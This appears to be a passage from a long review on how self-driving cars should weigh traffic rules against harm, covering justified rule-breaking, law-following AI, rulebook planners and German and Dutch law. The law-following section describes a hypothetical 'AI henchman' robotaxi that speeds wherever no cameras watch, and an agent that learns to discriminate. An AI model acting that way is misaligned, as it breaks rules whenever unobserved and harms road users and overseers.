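To be defensible, a deviation should have a reason from this list and also pass three tests that Singh and Singh adapt from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In the wrong-side case, the objective test is whether there is evidence that a collision was imminent. The subjective test is whether the car judged a collision to be imminent, even if mistakenly. The practical test is whether it was wise, in that traffic, to risk several head-on collisions to avoid a minor one. The headlights example would presumably fail the practical test, since an unlit car endangers everyone nearby.

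Singh and Singh add a limit based on foreseeability, from the American case *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*. Railway workers helped a man with a package onto a moving train. He dropped the package, which contained fireworks, and the explosion knocked over a scale that injured a woman further along the platform. The court held that the railway was not negligent because the workers could not have foreseen the injury. Singh and Singh conclude that an agent has no duty to break a rule if it couldn't have predicted the harm from following it. A car waiting at a red light would then do no wrong by delaying an ambulance it could not detect, but might do wrong if its microphones had picked up the siren.

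The legal evidence for these criteria is uneven. The most relevant case is a 1910 Vermont decision that a family caught in a storm could tie their boat to a private dock. Singh and Singh found no case law on speeding to hospital. They suggest that officials tend to overlook such speeding if nobody gets hurt and condemn it if somebody does, but a car can't use that standard because it has to decide before the outcome is known. Their example of an objectively valid deviation in the public interest is the ban on smoking in aircraft, but the ban is a rule rather than a deviation from one. They also acknowledge that none of their vehicle examples has reached a court.

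To make the criteria usable by software, Singh and Singh write each reason as a defeasible argument. For example, an agent ought to protect its client's interest, and deviating from a certain rule would protect that interest, so the agent should deviate. A set of critical questions, including the three tests, can defeat the conclusion. Almost all the difficulty is in answering those questions. Singh and Singh suggest asking a human in hard cases, or training a system on past user interactions to answer them.

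### A simulated car hears a siren

*Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) models a car that makes such a choice. An emergency vehicle needs the car's lane, and the car can move over only by crossing the line beside it, which may be solid or dashed. If it crosses a solid line, other drivers will honk.

Active inference is a theory, originally about brains, in which an agent predicts what it will observe under each available plan and favours the plan whose predictions best match its preferences. It scores each plan $\pi$ by a quantity called expected free energy, and lower is better:

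$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,P(o \mid c)\big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\big[H[P(o \mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

The risk term measures how far the observations $o$ that the agent predicts differ from those it prefers. The ambiguity term measures how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the true state $s$ of the world. Constant and colleagues add $c$, which stands for the legal context. The car's preferences depend on this context, so a siren can change them without anyone rewriting the car's rules.

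The car has a mild preference for reaching the other lane in normal conditions and a much stronger one in an emergency. In both cases, it prefers not to honk. The car initially assigns a 12.5% probability to an emergency. The siren signal is right 87.5% of the time, so by Bayes' rule, hearing it once raises that probability to 50%.

Constant and colleagues ran the model under seven conditions, with ten decisions in each. With a solid line and no emergency, the car stayed in its lane. When a solid line later became dashed, it waited for the change and then crossed. With a solid line and an emergency, it crossed straight away despite the honking. Its confidence in its plan stayed low while the context was unclear and jumped when the siren made the context clear. Constant and colleagues suggest displaying this confidence to other drivers as a coloured light on the roof.

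The simulation shows that one set of preferences can produce both ordinary compliance and an emergency override, but not that the override is safe or justified. Constant and colleagues chose the preferences to illustrate the method, and they did not model collisions, so the worst outcome for the car is being honked at. The run with a solid line and no emergency did not include a false siren, so it does not test whether the car would cross the line by mistake.

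The car also respects the solid line only because other drivers honk, and would have no reason to respect it if they stopped. Singh and Singh insist on the reverse order, that the legitimacy of an act determines what sanctions it deserves. Constant and colleagues also treat the duty to make way as a legal norm that overrides the rule about the line. If the law does rank the two norms that way, the car is applying an exception, and a single entry in a superiority relation would have had the same effect.

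### The case for following the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, worry about agents that break the law too readily. They contrast two kinds of loyal agent. A law-following agent serves its user but refuses to do anything illegal for them. An "AI henchman" obeys the law only when breaking it would be bad for the user. A robotaxi built as a henchman would speed wherever there were no cameras. The article covers agents that work through a computer and excludes robots, so applying it to cars extends its argument.

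O'Keefe and colleagues argue for having agents follow the law instead of giving them good values, because in practice the developer would choose those values. They cite the anger in 2024 when Google's image generator, which the company had tuned to show a range of people, drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. Elected legislatures make laws, and courts can review them. People largely agree on where to find the law, its rules are usually clearer than moral maxims, and there is an established way to settle disputes about what it means.

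The argument from legitimacy is strong for traffic rules, because a manufacturer that ranks the vehicle's progress above a rule makes that choice for pedestrians and cyclists who never agreed to it. The argument from precision is weaker, because traffic law is full of vague words like "safe" and "considerate". But a court can rule on what "safe" means, while nobody has the authority to rule on what the terms in a company's list of values mean.

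O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an agent might sometimes take an action that may be illegal, and they consider it far more important that it refrain from murder than from jaywalking. They think the case for their proposal is strongest in government, and are unsure when the law should require it of private companies. On this reading, the proposal might not forbid a robotaxi from crossing a solid line to make way for an ambulance.

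O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how an AI agent should work out what the law requires, and the answer partly determines how a law-following car would treat a defence such as necessity. One option they discuss is for the agent to predict what a court would decide. A car could then go ahead with a manoeuvre if it predicted that a court would find it lawful because it was necessary. But in some legal systems necessity may only excuse the driver, so the act stays unlawful but goes unpunished. A car that refuses all unlawful acts would then have to refuse a manoeuvre for which no court would punish a human. They add that an agent's prediction must not count on bribing the judge or hiding evidence. Similarly, a car should not treat a low chance of getting a ticket as a sign that speeding is legal.

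### Objections from the Cambridge workshop

More than forty scholars met in Cambridge in August 2025 to discuss the proposal, and Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise the criticisms. One is that an agent that always obeys the law has much the same effect as perfect enforcement, which people resent even for laws they support. Zurich, for instance, scrapped a speed camera that had issued millions in fines. Legislators may also have written some rules assuming that nobody would enforce them strictly. On a single-lane road, a car that never exceeds the limit also holds everyone behind it to the limit.

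A law-following car also needs a way to interpret the law. A textualist car follows the wording of the rule, so it waits behind the parked van because the line is solid. A purposivist car follows the rule's purpose. If it interprets the line as a way to prevent head-on collisions, it drives round the van when the road is empty. This car is following the law too, but its reasoning is very close to Bench-Capon and Modgil's. Choosing the law over values therefore keeps values out of the software only if the designer also chooses a literal reading, which can cause harm.

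The workshop also discussed how an agent might learn to discriminate without instruction, such as by refusing requests from men more often because men commit more violent crime. A car that had to judge whether a passenger's medical emergency was real could develop a similar bias, such as trusting passengers from some districts more than others.

### Who ranks the values

Bench-Capon and Modgil accept that a car needs a ranking that its society would find acceptable. They suggest deriving one from court decisions, which often show what a judge considered more important, or from stories with a moral.

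Their own examples show that stories can support opposite rankings of values. They use one diagram of states and actions to represent both Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper and the parable of the prodigal son. In both, someone who has wasted the summer asks for food from someone who has worked. The fable puts justice above mercy, so the ant refuses and the grasshopper starves, whereas in the parable mercy comes first and the father forgives his son and feeds him. Court decisions have more authority than stories, but several rankings may fit the same decisions, and traffic judgments provide as little evidence for rankings as they do for exceptions.

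In practice, someone at the manufacturer would have to choose, which is what O'Keefe and colleagues object to. A regulator could publish an official ranking instead. That would answer most of the objection, but a car that followed the ranking would be following something very much like law.

### Whether cars would find reasons too easily

Good reasons to break a traffic rule are rare, so even an accurate system will usually be wrong when it decides to break one. Suppose a car has a good reason to run one red light in 10,000, and its software judges 99.9% of lights correctly, both when there is a good reason and when there isn't. Out of 10,000 red lights, the car will run about one with good reason and about ten without.

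Singh and Singh's tests would not remove these errors, because the car has to apply the tests with the same sensors and software that produced the errors. If it wrongly detects a siren, it will also misjudge the evidence for an emergency. The tests are more useful to someone who reviews the decision later with better information. While driving, a car could require independent signs of an emergency, such as a siren together with flashing lights in the rear camera. This would reduce false alarms but also slow the car's response to real emergencies.

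Strict compliance is also open to this problem if the car interprets rules by their purpose. Such a car can wrongly infer an exception as easily as a car that weighs values can wrongly infer that a violation is justified. A car that follows a rule's literal wording is less prone to this error, which is a good argument for literal compliance at red lights.

### One policy in thousands of cars

In the British example, a car that pulls out in front of oncoming traffic relies on the other driver being less reckless, which Bench-Capon and Modgil describe as normally an acceptable assumption. But the policy can fail when everybody adopts it, because if both cars run the same software, neither can be less reckless than the other. The first then pulls out because it predicts that the second will brake, and the second keeps going because it predicts that the first will wait behind the obstruction.

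Bench-Capon and Modgil raise the possibility of giving agents different rankings of values, partly because a single ranking would impose the designer's view of morality on everyone. In traffic, this would make vehicles harder to predict, because pedestrians who have learned how one robotaxi behaves at a crossing could be wrong about the next one, even if the two look identical.

Law-following cars also share mistakes, because an error in how the software interprets a rule affects every car in the fleet. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that a single judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following agent, and suggest giving such cases to a panel of judges picked at random from around the country. A shared policy does at least make errors easier to find and correct. When a human driver misjudges an emergency, other drivers don't learn from it, but a manufacturer can correct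 the same error in every car it has sold.

### When compliance does harm

O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to refuse illegal actions. This usually works well for software on a computer, because an agent can decline to send a fraudulent email without harming anyone. But a car that refuses to cross a line to make way for an ambulance keeps blocking it, and a car that refuses to leave its lane may hit whatever is ahead. Because strict compliance can also harm people, it needs to be justified like any other choice.

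The case for letting a car break a rule is therefore strongest when it is clear from outside the vehicle that someone faces serious harm, that compliance would contribute to it, and that the violation endangers nobody else. Crossing into an empty lane to make way for an ambulance can meet this standard, but rolling through a stop sign to save a few seconds cannot. The parked van falls between these cases because nobody is in danger and waiting only causes delay, so there is usually time to ask a human.

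Regulators can also decide in advance how cars should respond to many emergencies by writing new exceptions, which then have the public authority that O'Keefe and colleagues want. This still leaves emergencies that nobody considered and that give the car only seconds to respond. The car's response to these has to follow some ranking of what matters, even if its designers only programmed it to brake.

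## Ranking rules so the vehicle can choose the least serious violation

When every available path breaks some rule, the car needs to compare violations. It can score how badly each path breaks each rule and rank the rules by priority. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) called such a ranked set of rules a rulebook. They used the idea in the self-driving cars they were developing at nuTonomy, a subsidiary of the car-parts maker Aptiv. Aptiv explains the need for priorities with a case much like that of the delivery van, in which a car has to cross solid lane markings to get around a double-parked truck.

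### Scores and priorities

A rule in a rulebook is a function that gives each path a number. Zero means full compliance, and a higher number means a worse violation. The choice of function determines how the car behaves once it has to break the rule. Suppose the rule for a 45 km/h limit gives 1 to every path that exceeds it and 0 to the rest. If the car has to speed for a moment, slowing down again does not lower the path's score. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring a path by how long the car speeds, or by that time multiplied by the most it exceeds the limit. For collisions with people, they suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting someone will still brake as hard as it can.

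The designer then sets the priorities. One rule can outrank another, two rules can have equal rank, or the designer can leave a pair unranked. Path $x$ is at least as good as path $y$ if every rule on which $x$ does worse is outranked by a rule on which $x$ does better:

$$x \lesssim y \iff \forall r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y),\ \exists r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

Here $r(x)$ is path $x$'s score under rule $r$, and $r' > r$ means that $r'$ outranks $r$. If the designer ranks every pair of rules, the result is a lexicographic ordering. The vehicle compares paths on the top rule first and uses a lower rule only when paths tie on every rule above it.

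Many planners instead divide requirements into hard constraints, which a path must satisfy, and soft ones. In Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*, the computer scientist Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, who helped develop rulebooks, points out that this gives no guidance when every path breaks a hard constraint. The car must still do something, and with a rulebook, any finite list of paths includes at least one that no other path in the list outranks.

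### The stopped van

In this example, the car behind the van has three rules: keep enough clearance from the van, stay off the solid line, and avoid delay. The scores below are invented.

| Path | Clearance shortfall (metres) | Time over the line (seconds) | Delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Pass wide | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Pass close | 0.4 | 3 | 8 |

If clearance ranks first, passing close loses to both waiting and passing wide, even though it does better than passing wide on the other two rules. The choice between waiting and passing wide then depends on whether the designer ranks the line rule above or below the delay rule.

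If the line rule ranks above the delay rule, the car waits, because waiting scores 0 on the line rule and passing wide scores 6. It would wait however long the delay, even 6,000 seconds. It reaches the same result every time it replans, so it stays there until the van moves.

With the reverse ranking, the car passes wide, because passing delays it by 10 seconds and waiting would delay it by 600. But it would also cross the line to save one second if waiting delayed it by only 11.

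If the designer doesn't rank the delay and line rules against each other, the rules don't determine a single best path. Waiting does worse on delay, passing wide does worse on the line, and the two paths tie on clearance, the only rule ranked above either delay or the line. Neither path is therefore at least as good as the other, although both are better than the close pass.

A planner needs one path, so somebody eventually has to rank the unranked rules, but it can be useful to leave them unranked at first. Censi and colleagues prove that a designer can rank an unranked pair, or add a new rule below all the others, without reversing any strict preference that the original rulebook gave. A regulator could therefore publish a rulebook that puts clearance first and leaves the other two rules unranked. One manufacturer's cars might wait and another's might pass wide, but none that followed the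 rulebook would pass close. Slutsky recommends this division of labour in the Iowa State University article, with the law setting some base priorities and companies adding their own. Censi and colleagues say that priorities about safety and liability must come from regulation after public debate, not from engineers.

Censi and colleagues also tested their planner on a car passing a stationary vehicle. The planned path crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked above lane keeping, but the car squeezed past inside its own lane when the order was reversed. The car didn't wait in either case, because another rule at the top of the rulebook penalised any path that stayed blocked.

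That rule prevents an endless wait, but as a yes-or-no rule it would also make the car pass a van that was about to leave. A gentler version would count only delay beyond the first 60 seconds, and would rank just above the rule against crossing the line. The car would then wait for a van that will leave in 45 seconds but pass one that will stay for ten minutes. To apply this rule, the car has to predict when the van will leave.

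### How an exception differs from a low priority

A defeasible exception for drivers who pass an obstruction would remove the line rule before the car compared any paths. The car would then compare them only on clearance and delay, and with clearance ranked first it would pass wide. Nobody would have to rank the line rule against delay, and there would be no violation to log. Without the exception, a car that passes wide because delay outranks the line rule breaks that rule for six seconds.

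A superiority relation also ranks rules, but a rule that loses a conflict under it creates no duty. In a rulebook, an outranked rule still counts whenever paths tie on the rules above it. Suppose two wide passes have the same clearance and delay, but one puts the car over the line for six seconds and the other for nine. The rulebook ranks the shorter crossing higher. If an exception had removed the line rule altogether, the rules would not distinguish between the two passes, unless the exception covered only the time needed to pass.

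Rulebooks can be combined with exceptions by using defeasible deontic logic to establish which rules apply, then scoring the car's paths on those rules alone. This keeps the legal record accurate. If the local code has an exception to the rule against crossing the line, but the designer just gives that rule a low priority, the car will report a violation that never happened. The car will also fail to report a real violation if the designer invents an exception that isn't in the code.

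### Weights instead of ranks

Many planners use no ranking. They multiply each score by a weight, add the results and choose the path with the lowest total. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats this as the special case of a rulebook in which all rules have equal rank. Suppose the weights are 100 for each metre of missing clearance, 10 for each second over the line and 1 for each second of delay:

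$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Wait:}\quad & 100(0) + 10(0) + 600 = 600\\
\text{Pass wide:}\quad & 100(0) + 10(6) + 10 = 70\\
\text{Pass close:}\quad & 100(0.4) + 10(3) + 8 = 78
\end{aligned}$$

The car passes wide. If the van will leave sooner, waiting is a less serious violation, and the car waits once the delay falls below 70 seconds. No strict ranking of these three rules would make the car switch from passing to waiting as the delay gets shorter.

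A designer might have chosen these weights to rank clearance first, the line second and delay third. A car that followed that ranking strictly would wait, but with these weights it doesn't. Raising the weight on the line to 100 would only make the car pass close, for a total of 348. The line's weight would have to be above 184 to make the car wait out a 600-second delay and above 384 for 1,200 seconds, so no fixed weight is enough for every delay.

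Weights also allow the car to trade away clearance. If the close pass were only 0.3 metres short, its total would be 68 and the car would choose it. Wongpiromsarn objects that weighting makes safety one more goal to balance against others, and that people who examine the decision can't see that balance in a single total. A designer can limit this by ranking clearance first and giving the line and delay equal rank below it. Censi and colleagues allow designers to merge rules of equal rank into one weighted score. With the same weights, the car would still switch at 70 seconds, but it would never give up clearance to save time.

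Engineers like weights because they need less computation. To follow a strict ranking, a planner typically solves one optimisation problem for each priority level and a final one for performance, such as keeping to the desired speed. A weighted planner solves only one problem. In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026), Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues at Torc Robotics worked out when the two methods give the same result for convex problems, in which a blend of any two allowed paths is also allowed and its penalty is no greater than the same blend of their penalties.

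In their geometric condition, each achievable combination of violation scores and performance cost is a point, and each set of weights determines the tilt of a flat surface. The weights reproduce the ranking if a surface with that tilt can pass through the ranking's best point with every other achievable point on it or on its far side. The weights therefore do not have to differ greatly. In one of their examples, with two ranked rules, any two weights above 1 give the correct answer, even if they are equal.

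Engineers usually make the weights very unequal, for example in the ratio 100:10:1 for safety, law and comfort. When Hajieghrary and colleagues calculated suitable weights from recorded driving, the three weights were nearly equal in nine of eleven types of scenario. The problem with the usual weights was that comfort, the lowest priority, was set too low, at 10. Where the calculation set a minimum for comfort, it was about 89.

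No single set of calculated weights reproduced the ranking throughout a driving episode, and the median set had already failed at the next moment sampled. In the van example, weights can fail because the weight required for the line depends on a delay that keeps changing. Hajieghrary and colleagues suggest using the quick weighted method with a monitor that switches to the slower exact method when the weights seem to have failed, but their monitor caught only some of the failures.

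### A rulebook in real time

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) presents a weighted controller called W-SQP and scores it against a rulebook of 25 rules. Ten times a second, the controller plans the next three seconds of driving. It handles nine families of rules in four tiers, with weights of $10^8$ for safety, $10^5$ for regulations, $10^2$ for comfort and 1 for efficiency. Twelve of the 25 rules, including those on stop signs and on yielding at crosswalks, have no term of their own in the controller.

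The team ran W-SQP in simulation on 150 scenes recorded by Waymo. With a 90-millisecond limit on the solver, the median plan took 28 milliseconds and the longest took 104. Without the limit, one plan took 5.74 seconds. W-SQP's average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a replay of the human driver and about 92% for two simpler planners. These percentages count a rule as obeyed whenever it does not apply, so they are useful only for comparing drivers.

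Separating the tiers improved compliance. When the team gave all four tiers the same weight, W-SQP fell 0.9 percentage points behind the human driver on these rules. Raising every weight to $10^8$ made the gap slightly larger, so heavy penalties alone do not explain the improvement. The average also includes rules on which W-SQP did worse than the human, by 2.3 points on the speed limit and 2.9 points on keeping off surfaces where cars cannot drive.

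W-SQP favours high-priority rules without strictly enforcing their priority. One reason is that it squares each violation, so small ones add very little penalty. Going one centimetre past the safety margin at the road's edge for one time step adds a penalty of $10^8 \times 0.01^2 = 10{,}000$, while exceeding the speed limit by one metre per second adds $10^5 \times 1^2 = 100{,}000$. Given only these two options, the controller would cross the safety margin, although the safety weight is a thousand times larger. Hajieghrary and colleagues prove in *Weight Certificates* that with squared penalties, no finite weight fully removes a violation of this kind if breaking the rule would improve the rest of the plan. The team squared the violations anyway because it made the solver more reliable.

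A short planning horizon causes a separate problem for a car behind a van. A three-second plan can count at most three seconds of delay from waiting. With the weights from the van example, a single second over the line carries a penalty of 10, which is more than the penalty for that delay, so a planner limited to that horizon would wait forever. Another part of the software has to predict the whole delay, or detect that the van is parked, and make the planner go round.

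### Tiny violations and thresholds

Strict ranking gives too much weight to small violations of high-ranked rules. If the wide pass left the clearance one millimetre short, a car that put clearance first would wait ten minutes rather than pass. The problem gets worse when the car has to predict what people will do. Almost any moving path carries some risk of a collision, and two paths rarely carry exactly the same risk, so the car would nearly always choose by the collision rule alone.

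Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, deals with this by giving each rule a threshold:

$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau) = \max\{\rho_r(\tau) - \gamma_r,\ 0\}$$

Here $\tau$ is a path and $\rho_r(\tau)$ is its risk of violating rule $r$. A designer might define this risk as the average violation or the worst possible one. Any risk up to the threshold $\gamma_r$ counts as zero, so paths can tie on a rule and lower-ranked rules can be used to choose between them.

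In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second is 25 metres from a group of pedestrians on the pavement, one of whom might step into the road. Slowing down makes this more likely, because some pedestrians would think the car was letting them cross. The probabilities used in the example are illustrative.

| Path | Probability of a collision | Impact speed squared | Other rules broken |
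|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.001 | 225 | None |
| Slow gently | 0.01 | 175 | Traffic flow, slightly |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | 0 | Traffic flow, passenger comfort |
| Keep going but move over | 0 | 0 | Lane keeping, by one metre |

Avoiding pedestrians ranks first and lane keeping second, with traffic flow and comfort below them. Even with this ranking, the designer can make any of the four paths win by changing how the rules measure risk and how much they tolerate. The car keeps going if a collision probability of 0.001 is acceptable. Otherwise it brakes, or moves over if the lane rule tolerates a deviation of one metre. If the designer considers only the worst case and tolerates an impact score of 200, the car may slow gently, which makes a collision ten times as likely as if it kept going. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no path is best for every attitude to risk, and that the method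 is useful because it makes the reasons for a choice explicit.

The thresholds are explicit, but the scores don't distinguish between risks below them. Once the designer accepts a probability of 0.001, a path with that risk scores the same as a path with none, so the collision rule gives the car no reason to prefer the safer one. A car that passed ten such groups a day at that risk would hit somebody about once every hundred days. The designer therefore needs to set the threshold according to how often the whole fleet will meet the situation, because a risk that seems negligible on one trip may not be across thousands of cars.

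### Changing the order to suit the situation

An order that works in one situation can be wrong in another. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) presents a driving-system benchmark with 19 rules, which could be ordered in more than $10^{35}$ ways. To make the choice manageable, it sorts the rules into seven groups and ranks the groups. A designer can move a whole group when the context changes. For an ambulance on duty, progress can rank above the rules about road layout, so that it may drive against traffic. For a car with weak brakes, keeping distance from others matters more than usual. At a busy junction, the rules that make the car predictable to others should move up.

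Chang and colleagues compared their default order with judgements from an earlier study in which people chose between pairs of paths in 92 scenarios. The rulebook matched the majority's choice on about 81% of pairs. A machine-learning model trained on these judgements matched it on 82%, and the typical participant on about 84%. When a program reordered the rulebook's groups separately for each scenario, the match rose to about 86%. The program chose each order to maximise agreement with the majority, so some of the gain may not carry over to new scenarios.

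In one scenario, several pedestrians walked up close to the car. Under the default ranking, the car changed lanes to keep its distance. Most people wanted it to stay on course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem and a sudden swerve could surprise other drivers. The program therefore ranked predictability above distance for that scenario. A car that always used this ranking would sometimes drive too close to people who had done nothing unexpected, so it has to recognise which situation it is in.

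The comparison does not show how to rank the line against delay, because the researchers could not include progress with the data they had. A path that agrees with the majority may also still be unlawful.

How violations are scored can matter as much as how the rules are ranked. By default, the rule about staying on the correct side of the road applies to the car's whole outline. When Chang and colleagues applied it only to the car's centre, the rulebook's preference changed for 69 pairs of paths, and agreement with people fell by two percentage points. A car could then pass the van with two wheels over the line and score no violation, however highly the rule ranked.

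Chang and colleagues suggest that future rulebooks should distinguish violations the car causes from those others cause. Censi and colleagues had already tried this for collisions. In their simulation, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, too close for the car to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When collisions that were the car's fault ranked as more serious, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, which avoided fault but made the impact faster.

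## What the law permits when passengers and bystanders cannot both be protected

In that simulation, the designers' ranking determined which vehicle the car hit. When a passenger and a pedestrian are at risk, designers' legal duties to both limit the rankings they can choose. A company that carries passengers must take reasonable care of them, and a manufacturer must build a car that is reasonably safe to ride in. Both must also take care not to injure people outside the car, who have no contract with either company.

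How these duties conflict depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose a lorry drifts into the car's lane. The car can brake and take the impact, which will probably kill its passenger, or mount the pavement and probably kill a pedestrian. The philosopher Philippa Foot argued in 1967 that the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to save, which suggests the car should brake. Now suppose instead that a pedestrian steps into the road too close for the car to stop. The car can hit her or steer into a wall, which will probably kill the passenger. Foot's distinction doesn't settle this case because the car kills someone either way.

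### Germany's ethical rules

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car industry executives and a bishop to write guidelines for automated driving. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) produced 20 rules, which are recommendations rather than law. Rules 7 to 9 deal with unavoidable harm.

Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. The Commission saw that property damage can also hurt people, for example by causing an oil spill or cutting off a city's electricity. It adopted the rule anyway because cars can apply it and it should prevent the most harm in most cases.

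According to Rule 8, nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is ethically beyond question. Rule 9 nevertheless strictly prohibits any distinction based on age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits "offsetting" victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Under the same rule, the parties who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

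The Commission reconciles the ban on offsetting with the permission to reduce injuries by arguing that a programmer does not know who will be in the accident. If the program lowers every road user's risk equally, it was in the interest even of the people it eventually kills, much as compulsory vaccination is in everyone's interest although it harms a few. But the Commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person in an emergency to save several others. It thought the answer might differ when several people are already in danger and the only question is how many will survive, though its members could not agree on this.

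Few programs could lower everyone's risk equally. One that minimises deaths favours people who travel in groups, because it would steer away from a full bus and towards a lone cyclist. Cyclists might still be safer than they are among human drivers, but they would gain less than bus passengers. Read literally, the condition would rule out most programs that count victims. A weaker condition, that nobody's risk increases, would allow many of them.

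The Commission also held that nobody may impose a duty on a car's user to die for others, so protecting oneself does not automatically rank below protecting innocent people. However, the user's side must not sacrifice uninvolved people. A pedestrian on the pavement has nothing to do with the lorry, so in that case the car should brake. The pedestrian in front of the wall is using the road, and the rules do not specify whether this makes her involved.

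Von Ungern-Sternberg (2017), in *Autonomous Driving*, shows that whom an unstoppable car may hit depends on how the legislator defines the group that bears the risk of being killed by it. That group could be anyone within the car's reach, all road users including pedestrians on pavements, people on the roadway, or only people in the lane the car is already using. She thinks predictability is the best reason for a narrow definition. If a car may never leave its lane to hit someone else, other people can plan accordingly.

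### What the German Act and other regulators require

Germany's parliament made some of these rules binding in 2021, when it also introduced the stop-and-ask procedure. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires a driverless vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system with these features:

- It is designed to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it must harm one legally protected interest or another, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority.
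- If it must endanger one human life or another, it does not weight them by personal characteristics.

The Act leaves out both the ban on offsetting and the protection for uninvolved people. It neither forbids nor requires a car to hit one person to save five.

The Act did not rule out favouring passengers either. Sitting in the car is not a personal characteristic in the way that age is, so a car that always saved its occupants could arguably have complied. A 2022 ordinance closed this gap. If a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's, it must not give the occupants' protection priority. This is called the "Mercedes rule" because a Mercedes representative had said that the company's cars would put their occupants first. The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, sets the same limits on using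 personal characteristics and favouring occupants.

The Mercedes rule forbids favoring passengers but does not require favoring bystanders. In the wall case, a car that weighed both lives equally would comply, and so would one that always spared the pedestrian.

The duty to reduce harm can conflict with the ban on using personal characteristics, because some people survive collisions better than others. Von Ungern-Sternberg quotes a finding that when two cars collide, a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. A car that could estimate age and minimised expected deaths would therefore tend to steer towards younger people. Section 1e seems to prohibit this, even though ignoring age might lead to more deaths. Designers could comply by having the car predict injuries as if everyone had the same average body, while still accounting for the speed and angle of impact.

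Section 2 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the Secretary of State to prepare a statement of safety principles. These must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The government asked for evidence on the principles in June 2025. Section 2 sets no rule for dividing risk between passengers and other people. A car could improve safety overall by making its passengers much safer and pedestrians slightly less safe. To prevent this, the principles would need a separate test for people outside the vehicle.

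### Dilemmas as risk management

In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, an independent group advising the European Commission preferred to judge the whole drive, not only the final choice (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). The group noted that the outcomes of a car's options may be uncertain, and that it is hard to identify the moment when ordinary risk becomes a dilemma. It added that letting a car actively choose to hit a particular person may be unlawful.

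Bonnefon and colleagues consider a car's behaviour in a dilemma acceptable by default if the car followed their principles throughout and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. An investigator of the wall case would first ask whether the car should have slowed down when it detected a pedestrian near the kerb. They also accept that a car may sometimes break a traffic rule for safety if it can explain why, but not for comfort or efficiency.

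One of their principles for distributing risk compares each group's share of the harm with its share of the time spent on the road. Suppose cyclists account for 4% of the hours and 12% of the deaths, while car occupants account for 80% of the hours and 48% of the deaths. The ratio is 3 for cyclists and 0.6 for occupants. Regulators could then require automated cars to give cyclists more room, even if this left less room for other cars, provided total harm to car occupants did not rise above its current level. If automation would otherwise halve deaths among occupants, regulators could give up part of that improvement to protect cyclists. Occupants would be less safe than they might have been, but as a group no worse off than today.

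This approach suits a planner because a planner deals with small risks far more often than with certain deaths. But a car may do everything right and still have half a second to choose between hitting a pedestrian and hitting a wall. The default test seems to permit either choice, so it protects a careful manufacturer but doesn't determine which choice to program.

### Liability as indirect guidance

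Liability rules determine who pays after an accident, and they give people a reason to avoid some accidents more than others. Under Article 185 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act, the owner of a motor vehicle is liable for harm to people outside motor vehicles, even if the driver was not negligent and broke no rule. The owner's only defence is to prove force majeure.

Prakken explains that the force majeure defence is narrow. It excludes technical defects and, generally, unusual weather. A mistake by a pedestrian or cyclist over 14 counts only if it was so improbable that the driver could not reasonably be required to allow for it. Cycling without lights and suddenly crossing the road are not improbable enough. If the pedestrian or cyclist is under 14, the defence applies only if the child acted with a recklessness close to intent. Prakken concludes that drivers should make any reasonable sacrifice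 to avoid hitting pedestrians and cyclists, and that courts very rarely consider a sacrifice unreasonable.

Dutch courts have hardly ever had to decide whether it would be unreasonable to sacrifice a passenger's life to protect others. In the closest case Prakken found, a driver swerved into the left lane at night because a roe deer had run out of the forest, and crashed into another car. According to a legal study he cites, the Dutch Supreme Court held that the driver could not be expected to choose a real risk of serious harm to himself.

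A manufacturer should not treat this case as permission to put passengers first. The other party was in a car, so on Prakken's account the general rules of tort applied rather than Article 185, which gives pedestrians and cyclists stronger protection. The driver was also reacting to a sudden danger to himself, whereas a manufacturer decides in advance on behalf of its customers.

Article 185 does not settle the wall case either. An owner whose car hits the pedestrian will almost certainly have to pay, but might have to pay even if the car did the best thing possible. The payment therefore does not show that the car should have hit the wall. Prakken thinks designers should worry less about such dilemmas and more about careful driving that prevents them, because Dutch case law has the same emphasis.

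### Necessity when lives conflict

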